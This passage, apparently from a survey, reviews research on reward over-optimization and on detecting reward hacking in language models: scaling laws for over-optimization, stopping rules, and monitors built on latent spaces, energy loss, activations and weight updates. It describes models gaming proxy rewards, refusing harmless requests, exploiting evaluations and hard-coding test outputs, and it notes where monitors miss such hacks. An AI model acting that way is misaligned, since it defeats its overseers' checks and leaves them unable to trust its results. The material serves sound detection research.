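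1. **Recover the reward.** For each prompt, a network receives one answer from the trained model and four from the initial one, and learns to give the trained model's answer the highest score. This score is the inferred reward.
2. **Split it into features.** A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a combination of a few active features, breaks the score into a sum of contributions. Each feature tends to respond to one recognizable pattern, such as a needless caveat.
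3. **Find the suspicious features.** On a set of known hacked answers, the method looks for features that raise the reward and contribute at least two standard deviations more than usual. If a feature normally contributes 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.5 on hacked answers puts it four standard deviations above normal.
4. **Score new answers.** The anomaly score is the size of the suspicious features' combined contribution.

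Beigi and colleagues first checked the inferred rewards against five known reward models and found rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.89. Policies trained on the inferred rewards won 46% to 49% of comparisons with the originals, where 50% would mean a judge could not tell them apart.

They then tested detection on three kinds of reward hacking. The AUROCs, compared with using the proxy reward itself or a simple rule such as answer length, were:

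| Kind of hacking | IR³ | Proxy reward | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic over-optimization | 91% | 72% | 58% |
| Padded answers | 88% | 68% | 79% |
| Needless refusals | 86% | 71% | 63% |

The comparison favors IR³ because it is the only one of the three methods that uses labeled examples of the hack. A classifier trained directly on the same examples would have been a fairer baseline. The abstract also claims precision above 90% in identifying hacking features, but the reported results contain no precision figures.

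Beigi and colleagues also used the suspicious features to repair the models. The most effective of their four methods on synthetic over-optimization continues training on the other features and subtracts a penalty for the suspicious ones. It reduced the gap between proxy and true reward from 1.86 to 0.41 and raised the true reward from 3.52 to 4.38. The model's refusal rate fell from 23.4% to 8.2% on harmless requests and rose slightly on harmful ones.

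The method's need for labeled examples is a bigger limitation than its accuracy. The inferred reward explains every change that training caused, good or bad, so someone has to supply roughly 100 to 500 hacked answers to separate the good changes from the bad. An engineer who has those answers already knows what the hack looks like. The method also works only after training has ended, so it can't give advance warning of a hack.

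## Where the true score peaks when a language model is trained on a learned reward

Developers who train a language model on human feedback first train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then optimize the language model against its scores. Measuring the true reward at every stage would require paying people for new judgments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, avoids this cost by using a large reward model in place of people. Several later studies copy this design to examine over-optimization, in which the proxy reward keeps rising after the true reward has begun to fall.

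### A reward model in place of human judges

Gao and colleagues took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, and treated its score as the true reward. They call it the gold reward model. The experiment has four steps:

1. A language model answers each prompt twice, and the gold model marks the answer it scores higher. This produces 100,000 comparisons, of which 10% serve only for validation.
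2. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learn to predict the gold model's choices. These are the proxies.
3. A policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, optimizes its answers against one proxy.
4. The experimenters record the gold score of the answers as optimization proceeds.

They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averages zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of 1.

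The experiments used two optimization methods. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence from the starting model is then ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. The other method, reinforcement learning with PPO, changes the model's weights.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score R followed a different curve for each method:

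- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly that rise slows and then reverses with further optimization. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several, not by deriving them from a theory. The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small d.

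### Finding the peaks

The gold score peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd.

Suppose α is 1 for both methods, and β is 0.25 for best-of-n and 0.5 for reinforcement learning. These values are invented:

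| d | KL divergence | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 (peak) | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 0.87 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 1.23 |

With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at about 147 answers per prompt. A developer who sampled 1,000 answers would still get a gold score of 0.95, and losing the whole gain would take about 24 million answers. The divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so best-of-n over-optimizes slowly as n increases, at least when the curve has this shape.

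Reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to training time. The gold score therefore also rises and falls smoothly over a training run. But the same divergence doesn't represent the same amount of optimization in both methods. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

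Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, before they ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10. The new data followed the curve, which is the best evidence for the formula.

### Why the gold score rises and then falls

The early rise is expected when picking the best of several random draws. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the classical result that the largest of n standard normal values averages slightly less than √(2 ln n). Since the divergence is close to ln n − 1 for large n, even a perfect judge would produce gains roughly proportional to d.

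Random errors in the proxy reduce these gains but don't reverse them. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, an answer that scores 2 points higher than another under the proxy scores 1 point higher on average under the gold model. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, which Gao and colleagues connect with α. They attribute the fall in the gold score, and most of β, to the extremal variant, in which optimization reaches answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.

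The constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted all sizes, and β fell as the proxy grew. A small fall in β can move the peak a long way, because β is in the exponent of the formula for the peak's position. In the example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raises the true score there from 1.36 to 1.79.

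More comparisons also helped, but α and β changed less regularly with the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, while a single pass over four times as much data gave a much better score.

Developers can also collect new comparisons and retrain the proxy during training. If α and β stay the same each time and the distances are additive, splitting a distance d into k rounds raises the final gold score by βd ln k. Four rounds, each ending at its own peak, would then gain four times as much as one. These gains can't continue indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues expect the rule to fail beyond some number of rounds.

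### Smooth curves and the jumps in the simulators

Policy size had surprisingly little effect on where the gold score peaked. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same for both. In Pan and colleagues' simulators, by contrast, larger policies often earned less true reward, and the drop was sometimes sudden.

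The two results don't contradict each other, since Pan and colleagues compared networks whose sizes differed by a factor of at least 100, while Gao and colleagues tested two sizes a factor of five apart. The closest counterpart to the language model curves is the curve for Pan and colleagues' Riverraid agent, whose true reward rose and then fell during training.

Averaging over many questions also smooths the curves. Gao and colleagues give the example of "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. From 100 to 1,000 answers, it was one about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, and at 30,000 it was one about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold score for a single question therefore jumps up and down as n grows, but the jumps come at different values of n for different questions,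 so they average out. A traffic simulator has no such variety of questions, and when a policy learns to stop cars on the ramp, the change affects every rollout.

The example also shows a weakness in the design, because the gold model scored the pothole above the sponge. The experiments measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model, not how far either departs from what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, and they warn that a policy able to deliberately manipulate its scorer might go through phase changes that break the trends.

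### A geometric explanation

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the same rise and fall geometrically. It represents each policy as a point, given by the policy's occupancy measure, and each reward as a direction. The points for all policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and sharp corners, and each corner is a policy that never acts at random. Training on the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction as far as the polytope allows.

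Suppose the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction is less than 90°. Inside the solid, the policy moves straight along the proxy's direction, so the true reward rises too. When the policy reaches a face, it can't continue straight, so it slides along the face in whatever direction still increases the proxy. That direction may be more than 90° from the true reward's, and then the true reward falls.

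Here is an example in the plane with invented numbers. The true reward's direction is (1, 0) and the proxy's is (0.6, 0.8), so the angle between them is about 53°. The policy starts at (0, 0).

- It first moves 5 units in the proxy's direction, to (3, 4). The proxy reward rises from 0 to 5 and the true reward from 0 to 3.
- There it meets a wall, along which it can move in the direction (−0.6, 0.8). After 2.5 units it reaches a corner at (1.5, 6). The proxy reward is now 5.7, but the true reward has fallen to 1.5.

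The slope of the true reward changes abruptly at the wall, but the true reward itself doesn't jump. It can jump between fully trained policies for different proxies. As the proxy's direction turns away from the true reward's, the best policy under the proxy stays at the same corner up to a critical angle, then switches to another corner.

To find out how common the fall is, Karwowski and colleagues created small environments, such as grids and random networks of states, and drew pairs of rewards at random. They mixed each pair in varying proportions to get proxies at different distances from the true reward. The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. This figure depends on how they drew the rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often the fall happens with proxies that engineers write.

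### Stopping before the peak

The same geometry yields a rule for when to stop. The engineer needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. At each step of training, divide the gain in proxy reward by the distance that the policy moves, and stop before the first step for which

(J_proxy(π′) − J_proxy(π)) / ‖η′ − η‖ < sin θ × ‖R_proxy‖.

Here π and π′ are the policies before and after the step, and η and η′ are their visit frequencies. ‖R_proxy‖ is the length of the proxy reward vector, counting only directions in which policies can differ.

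In the example this length is 1, and sin 53° is 0.8. Before the wall, the proxy gains 1 per unit of distance, so training continues. Along the wall it gains only 0.28, so the rule stops training at (3, 4), where the true reward is highest. A gain of 0.28 means the policy is moving at 74° to the proxy's direction. If the true reward's direction were 53° from the proxy's on the far side, it would be at 127° to the movement, and the true reward would fall.

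Because the rule protects against every true reward within the angle θ of the proxy, it can stop while the true reward is still rising. Suppose the true reward's direction is (−0.28, 0.96), which is also 53° from the proxy but on the other side. This reward also reaches 3 at the wall and would rise to 5.3 at the corner, but the rule still stops at the wall.

If θ is an upper limit, the rule prevents any fall in the true reward. It also stops training at the policy with the best worst case along the training path, provided that the proxy's gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking during training. If that gain doesn't shrink steadily, the rule may stop at a worse point, but it still prevents a fall. If θ is too small, the true reward can fall as far as it would without the rule.

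In the experiments, the rule prevented the fall every time, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it only where avoiding a fall is essential. Their environments were small enough for them to compute optimal policies directly. In larger ones, an engineer would have to estimate visit frequencies from rollouts, which takes a lot of computation and gives noisy results.

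### How the curves have held up

Later work supports the rise and fall in true score more clearly than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the trained models' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, but a quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. These data therefore don't distinguish the two formulas.

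Policies of different sizes do not always peak at the same divergence, although they did in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports runs that reward varied output instead of penalizing distance from the starting model. A 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimized severely at divergences that caused no immediate collapse in models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The different training method may explain the disagreement.

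In the most recent large test, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study how the peak depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt.

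The height of the peak grew in line with √(ln M), which increases by only 40% over this range. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. But ln M explained 99.0%, and the difference between that and √(ln M) was not statistically significant. For the two larger proxies trained on noiseless labels, √(ln M) fitted significantly better than ln M. The pattern persisted with noisy labels, about a third of which disagreed with the gold model's ranking.

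Aouad and colleagues also derive this growth from a simplified model in which the gold scores of possible answers are independent and normally distributed. If σ is their standard deviation and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use, the gain in gold score is at most

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The factor p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to the prompt. When K is small, the limit grows with d, which equals √K. Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), more optimization can't raise the limit, because the comparisons contain no further information about which answers are best. The divergence a developer allows should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

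This limit levels off but doesn't fall, so it explains the rise and the maximum gain but not the decline. The theory also assumes an ideal proxy that assigns each answer its expected gold score given the comparisons, so optimizing it further can't lower the expected gold score. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model. They did not train a policy or collect human preferences.

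The way true reward is measured also affects whether best-of-n looks harmful. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that, among methods that only sample and score answers, best-of-n is close to optimal for win rate but not for average reward. Win rate counts a narrow loss the same as a disastrous answer, so a few terrible answers can lower the average while barely changing the win rate.

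### The number of samples at the peak

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analyze best-of-n without assuming a formula for the curve. They replace each proxy score with its percentile u among the starting model's answers, from 0 to 1. If r(u) is the average true reward of answers at percentile u, the average true reward of the best of n is

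∫₀¹ r(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

Suppose r(u) = u − u¹⁰⁰. The true reward then rises with the percentile up to about the 95th and falls to zero at the very top. The integral is n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 100):

| Answers sampled (n) | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 |

The proxy is misleading only among the 5% of answers it scores highest. Even so, sampling 100 answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score gives no better a true score than taking the first answer, and sampling 1,000 gives a much worse one.

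Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, as n grows, any true reward that is bounded and never negative must keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. This theorem is too general. Suppose r(u) is 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles and above the 99th, and 0 elsewhere. The average true reward then rises from 0.41 at n = 1 to 0.63 at n = 3, falls to 0.29 at n = 25, and rises again to 0.95 at n = 300. The theorem holds if r(u) has only one peak. Without that condition, a developer who stops at the first decline may miss a better result at a larger n.

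Their method, HedgeTune, takes a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores and solves for the n at which the average true reward stops rising. It can also tune a softer version of best-of-n, which picks an answer at random but favors those with high proxy scores. In a test where Khalaf and colleagues reversed the proxy's ranking for the top 5% of answers, the tuned soft version got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about 50 samples onward.

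They then repeated the gold-model experiment with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and 44-million-parameter proxies. In some runs the gold score peaked and then fell, and HedgeTune located the peak. When the proxy scores conflicted with the gold scores throughout, the best choice was not to optimize.

### Predicting the peak without the true reward

No method can do this from proxy scores alone for every possible true reward. In the geometric example, the two true rewards share the same proxy and training path, but one peaks at the wall while the other is still rising there. The proxy reward doesn't show which of them the engineer cares about.

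A prediction therefore needs either some measurements of the true reward or an assumption in their place. Extrapolating the curves of Gao and colleagues requires estimating α and β from gold scores early in optimization. HedgeTune needs a sample of true scores once. The stopping rule needs only a limit on the angle, but setting a reliable limit usually requires some expert judgments. The formula for the number of comparisons contains p, which nobody knows for real prompts, so it gives how fast the allowed divergence should grow but not its value.

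A reward model's accuracy at telling good answers from bad is not a good substitute for testing it under optimization. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that accuracy may not match how well a reward model works in best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. An accuracy test mostly covers ordinary answers, while optimization pushes toward unusual ones.

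*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) comes closest to a forecast from proxy scores alone. It treats best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring incorrect ones. Suppose half of all answers are correct, with a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while incorrect answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Most answers that score above 1 are correct, but above 4, incorrect answers outnumber correct ones by about 17 to 1, so sampling too many answers makes the final choice worse.

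The paper derives a warning criterion that uses only the distribution of reward scores. The criterion works best when correct and incorrect answers form two separate humps in that distribution. It has not been tested where the humps merge, or where incorrect answers score higher on average and a developer would most need a warning.

For reinforcement learning, *EvalStop* (2026) compares rules for stopping training runs early. A rule based only on the training loss leveling off stopped 38.3% of the runs that were hacking the reward and 24.7% of the healthy ones. The loss levels off at a similar point in both kinds of run. A rule that also used scores from an outside evaluation stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs, and 98.3% of the runs it stopped were hacking. The outside evaluation partially measures the true reward, so this rule works only as long as the model doesn't learn to exploit the evaluation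 too.

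## Detecting over-optimized outputs from inside the reward model and the policy

No method can locate the peak in true reward from proxy scores alone. However, a reward model converts each answer into a list of internal values before scoring it, and two answers with the same score can differ widely in those values. The policy also has internal values, and several groups have searched both networks for signs of over-optimization.

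### A reward model with a bottleneck

This line of work begins with *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which starts from the observation that several explanations can fit the same human choices, so a reward model can learn to reward length instead of quality.

InfoRM makes the reward model summarize each answer before scoring it:

1. A language model reads the prompt and the answer, and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of, say, 128 numbers.
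2. The program draws each number from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. The resulting list is the answer's latent representation, a point in what is called the latent space.
3. A small network computes the reward from this list alone.

For each pair of answers that people have compared, training maximizes

ln P − β × (KL_chosen + KL_rejected).

P is the probability the model assigns to the human's choice, again 1/(1 + e^(−D)), where D is the chosen answer's reward minus the other answer's. Each KL term is the divergence between that answer's distribution over latent representations and a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension.

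The KL terms penalize information. A number that always has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds no penalty, but it carries no information about the answer. A number with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 has a divergence of ½(2² + 0.5² − 1 − ln 0.5²) ≈ 2.3. With β = 0.1, the setting that worked best, its penalty is 0.23, so it is worth keeping only if it lowers the loss for predicting human choices by more than that.

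Policies trained on InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than policies trained on an ordinary reward model, so the bottleneck seems to have weakened the preference for length. The objective does not guarantee this, because the bottleneck is meant to remove only information that does not help to predict the choices. If length does help, the objective favors discarding it only when other features make it redundant.

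Miao and colleagues also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy in a simulation with a gold reward model. The gold score fell late in training with an ordinary reward model but kept rising with InfoRM, even when a quarter of the comparisons had the wrong label. The score with InfoRM might still have peaked in a longer run.

### The Cluster Separation Index

To find over-optimized answers without a gold model, Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to look for excessive caution, answers that miss the user's intent, and repetitive or meaningless text. On two-dimensional maps of InfoRM's latent space, most of the answers GPT-4 flagged were far from the starting model's answers. In an ordinary reward model's latent space, outliers were often normal answers, so the method may work only with an information bottleneck like InfoRM's. In the main test, the policy was trained on an ordinary reward model and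 InfoRM was used only for monitoring, so the policy doesn't have to be trained on the model that monitors it.

The Cluster Separation Index, or CSI, summarizes these maps in one number:

1. Group the trained policy's answers with DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins points lying close together.
2. Find the center of each cluster.
3. Measure the distance from each center to the nearest answer from the starting model.
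4. Multiply each distance by the number of answers in the cluster, and add up the results.

For example, suppose 100 answers form one cluster early in training, and its center is 0.1 from the nearest original answer. The index is 100 × 0.1 = 10. If 20 of the answers later refuse harmless requests and form a second cluster at a distance of 5, the index rises to 80 × 0.1 + 20 × 5 = 108.

On a set of prompts asking for help, the index for the policy trained on an ordinary reward model jumped between steps 600 and 700 and then stayed high. Outliers appeared in the latent space at the same time. Miao and colleagues found that abrupt changes in the index coincided with new outliers on all 16 datasets they tested.

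This is weaker evidence of a sudden change in behavior than it seems, because clustering can make a gradual drift look like a jump. Suppose the 20 refusals move slowly away from the other 80 answers, with intermediate answers in between. As long as the intermediate answers connect the two groups, DBSCAN finds a single cluster, whose center may still lie close to ordinary answers. Once a gap opens, DBSCAN separates the groups and the index jumps, even though no answer has moved far since the previous step.

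The index can also miss outliers, because DBSCAN gives all isolated points the same label and the published pseudocode treats every label as a cluster. Two outliers on opposite sides of the map would then share a center in the middle, among normal answers, and add almost nothing to the index.

Miao and colleagues propose stopping training when the index changes by more than ten times its average change so far. A policy that worsened at a constant rate would never trigger this rule, since each change would equal the average. The rule also reacts to outliers that already exist, so it limits damage instead of predicting it. The tests of the index use GPT-4's labels rather than the gold scores from the simulation, so they can't show whether the index jumps before or after the true reward peaks.

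### Energy loss in the policy's final layer

A detector that needs a special reward model is inconvenient for developers who have already trained an ordinary one. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, looked inside the policy instead. A language model consists of a stack of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and outputs another. The energy of a hidden state is the sum of the absolute values of its numbers, and the energy loss of a layer is

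ΔE = energy of the input − energy of the output.

If the final layer turns (3, −2, 1) into (1.5, −1, 0.5), the energy falls from 6 to 3, so the energy loss is 3. An answer's energy loss is the average over its tokens.

In four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the final layer's energy loss rose gradually during reinforcement learning. Answers that GPT-4 labeled as hacks showed a larger increase than other answers from the same policy. People who checked GPT-4's labels agreed with more than 95% of them. Earlier layers behaved less consistently.

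Unlike the CSI, energy loss requires neither a bottleneck nor clustering, and it gives every answer its own score. But it also rises in answers that GPT-4 labels normal, so a detector needs a threshold. Miao and colleagues present distributions of energy loss without detection rates, so an engineer can't tell from the plots how many false alarms a given threshold would cause.

The theory behind energy loss is less convincing than the measurements. Miao and colleagues prove an upper limit on the mutual information between prompt and answer, which measures how much the answer depends on the prompt. Apart from constants, the limit is the average of (ΔE + α)², where ΔE is the energy loss and α is the mean output energy minus the mean input energy. If all these averages cover the same prompts, α is the mean energy loss with its sign reversed, so the limit depends on how much the loss varies between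 prompts, and a rise that affects every prompt equally leaves it unchanged. For example, the average is 1 whether two prompts have losses of 3 and 5 or 13 and 15.

The theorem implies that a higher energy loss lowers the limit only while the loss is below −α. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the effect above this threshold is an open question. Hacked answers have unusually high losses, so they are probably above it. A second theorem, based on the energy of the layer's output, does not depend on this threshold. There is also direct evidence from three models, in which answers with excessive energy loss depended less on the conversation they were replying to.

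The same paper uses energy loss as a training penalty by subtracting from the reward a multiple of the difference between the policy's energy loss and the starting model's on the same prompt. With Llama3-8B on general instructions, GPT-4 preferred this policy's answers 51% of the time and those of a policy trained with a KL penalty 20% of the time. Win rates also held up late in training, so the policy did not find an easy way around the penalty, or at least not one that GPT-4 detected.

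### Outliers by Mahalanobis distance

In a later paper, the group returned to the bottleneck and replaced the CSI with a statistical test. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measure how far an answer's latent representation s lies from those of the starting model by its Mahalanobis distance,

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)).

Here μ is the mean of the starting model's representations and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how widely they spread in each direction. In the simplest case, D counts standard deviations. Suppose the starting model's answers have a standard deviation of 2 along one axis and 0.1 along another, with no correlation between the axes:

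| Answer | Position relative to the mean | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis distance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.61 |
| B | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 5 | 0.000004 |

Answer A is farther away than answer B in ordinary distance, but the starting model often produces answers like A and almost never produces answers like B. The CSI uses ordinary distances, so it doesn't capture this difference. In a comparison on one model and dataset, the Mahalanobis distance clearly separated hacked answers from normal ones, but ordinary and cosine distances did not.

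The p-value is the chance that an answer from the starting model would lie at least as far out. It comes from the chi-squared distribution, which D² follows if the representations are normally distributed. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of the policy's answers with a p-value below some level, such as 0.01. Unlike the CSI, the MOP doesn't grow with the number of answers. It also has a natural baseline, since about 1% of the starting model's own answers should count as outliers at the 0.01 level.

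That baseline is only approximate because, as Miao and colleagues explain in footnotes, they first apply a mapping that makes hacked answers stand out more, and they filter out samples far from the center to bring the distribution closer to normal. If the filter removes unusual but harmless answers from the reference set, the estimated spread shrinks, and similar answers from the policy are more likely to count as outliers. Even with exact p-values, a policy could have a high MOP because it learned to write much better answers than the starting model. Polynomaly's detectors have the same limitation.

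Miao and colleagues tracked the MOP while training four language models, and examined outliers on 15 datasets. For policies trained on an ordinary reward model, the MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Like the CSI, the MOP can exaggerate how sudden a change is. With two dimensions, an answer counts as an outlier when its distance D exceeds about 3.03, so if D rose from 2.5 to 3.5 for all answers together, the MOP would jump from 0 to 100%. A plot of the average D over training would show whether the distances also rose suddenly.

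The distance also serves as a penalty during training. With Llama3-8B, adding it to InfoRM beat adding a KL penalty in 62.4% of comparisons on helpful prompts and lost in 16.8%. On harmlessness prompts, it won 32.0% and lost 26.0%. The MOP stayed low in these runs, but this is weak evidence that the policy had stopped hacking, because training pushed down the same distance that the MOP measures. The win rates judged by GPT-4 are better evidence, and they did not fall late in training.

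### Reading the policy's activations

The detectors described so far need no examples of hacking, but Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, trained a classifier on a model that hacks and one that doesn't. They fine-tuned the language models Falcon3-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B using adapters, which are small sets of additional weights. They trained a clean adapter on ordinary instructions and a hacking adapter on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that game the stated evaluation on mostly harmless tasks. They trained four more adapters on mixtures with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking data.

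The monitor works as follows:

1. At each token, record the hidden states in the last four layers.
2. For each layer, a sparse autoencoder, as in IR³, turns the hidden state into features. A standard statistical method then compresses them.
3. A linear classifier for each layer estimates the probability that the features come from the hacking adapter.
4. Average the probabilities over all tokens and layers, and flag the answer if the result is at least 0.5.

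The autoencoders and classifiers trained only on the clean and the fully hacking adapter, so the mixtures were new to them. To grade the monitor, Wilhelm and colleagues compared its decisions with GPT-4o's judgment of each finished answer. The F1 scores were:

| Share of hacking data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (clean) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
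| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% (hacking) | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

As with Polynomaly, these scores are hard to interpret without knowing the score for flagging everything. That score would be about 0.95, as high as the best score on any mixture, if GPT-4o judged 90% of an adapter's answers to be hacks, but less than 0.1 if it judged only 5% to be hacks.

Wilhelm and colleagues give no false-positive rates. An F1 of 1.000 means the monitor raised no false alarms on the clean adapter, but that is one of the two adapters it learned from. For someone who fine-tunes models regularly, its behavior on a new adapter trained on different harmless data, such as medical or legal questions, matters more. The classifier's labels record only which adapter produced a token, not whether the answer was a hack, so it could have learned to recognize the style of the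 ordinary instructions and might flag the new adapter.

The monitor's average probability rose with the share of hacking data, roughly steadily for Falcon and Llama and with some leveling off for Qwen. The results showed no sign of a threshold below which the activations looked clean. However, the experiment doesn't address whether activations change before a model begins to hack, because the share of hacking data is not a measure of training time and all these mixtures contained hacks from the start.

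When a model reasons before it answers, the timing of the signal depends on the model. In Llama the signal was strongest early and then faded, while in Qwen it grew toward the end, so an early check on Qwen might miss the hack. For models that reason first, the monitor averages token scores over the reasoning only, so it can raise an alarm before the final answer appears. But an average can hide a small share of high scores. If a tenth of the tokens score 0.95 and the rest 0.3, the average is 0.365, and the monitor passes the answer.

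### The direction of weight updates

Training leaves traces in the weights as well as in the activations. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary workshop paper, examines the difference between a weight matrix at some training step and the same matrix before training. Singular value decomposition splits this difference into a sum of simple parts. Each part responds to one pattern in the matrix's input and pushes the output in one direction. The largest part's direction is the dominant direction of the update.

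Deng and colleagues measure how much this direction turns by taking the cosine of the angle between the dominant directions at steps 20 and 80. A change from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6) gives a cosine of 0.8, or an angle of about 37°, while a change from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8) gives a cosine of 0.6, or an angle of about 53°.

Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained on mathematics problems whose prompts contained an exploitable loophole. Averaged over layers, the similarity was about 0.8 in a clean run and roughly 0.2 lower in a hacking run, where it fell below 0.1 in some layers. Comparing the five largest directions instead of one gave slightly lower values for both runs but a similar gap.

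An engineer could look for this signal by saving the weights at regular intervals and checking for a drop in similarity. Interpreting the drop requires comparing it with a clean run of the same model on similar data, which requires an environment without the loophole. If the engineer has such an environment, training in it may be better than detecting hacks elsewhere. Deng and colleagues report no threshold or error rates, and a single pair of runs can't show how much the similarity varies between clean runs. A model that learns a new honest method halfway through training might also change direction.

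The timing doesn't suggest an early warning either. Under ordinary training, the proxy reward approached its maximum within about 50 steps, so hacking became dominant between steps 20 and 80, the two points compared.

The paper mainly aims to prevent reward hacking, which requires less than detecting it. The method gets a set of trusted directions from a few steps of supervised training on clean data, then removes the part of each reinforcement learning update that lies outside them. After two passes through the data, ordinary training had a true reward of 0, while the constrained runs still had 0.51 to 0.53. This supports the idea that hacking involves directions outside the trusted set. But removing part of each update also makes it smaller, so slower learning may explain part of the delay in hacking.

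### References, known hacks and transfer

| Detector | Clean reference | Known hacks | Access to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSI and MOP | Answers from the starting model | None | Answers only |
| Energy loss | Energy loss of the starting model | None | Hidden states |
| Activation monitor | Clean adapter | A fully hacking adapter | Hidden states |
| Update directions | Clean training run | None | Weights at several steps |

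Of these detectors, only the CSI and MOP would work on a policy whose weights are secret, though they require a reward model with a bottleneck. The activation monitor needs the most knowledge of the hack, but it is the only one with published scores for individual answers. The others can run without known hacks, but a developer would still need some labeled hacks to choose a threshold for energy loss or to check that outliers in the latent space are harmful.

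None of the five papers tests its detector on a kind of hack clearly different from those it was designed around. Miao's group varied the prompts widely and included a summarization task, but GPT-4 checked for the same few behaviors each time, so a fluent, relevant but subtly wrong answer would have counted as normal. The mixtures in the activation experiment contain different amounts of hacking data, but the hacks all come from one dataset. The results on update directions are based on a single loophole.

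Coding would be a hard test for detection. A program that stores the expected outputs of its tests can be short, tidy and on topic, and so match none of the behaviors in GPT-4's guidelines. A reward model trained on conversations might place it among ordinary answers.

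## Coding models that begin to game their tests partway through training

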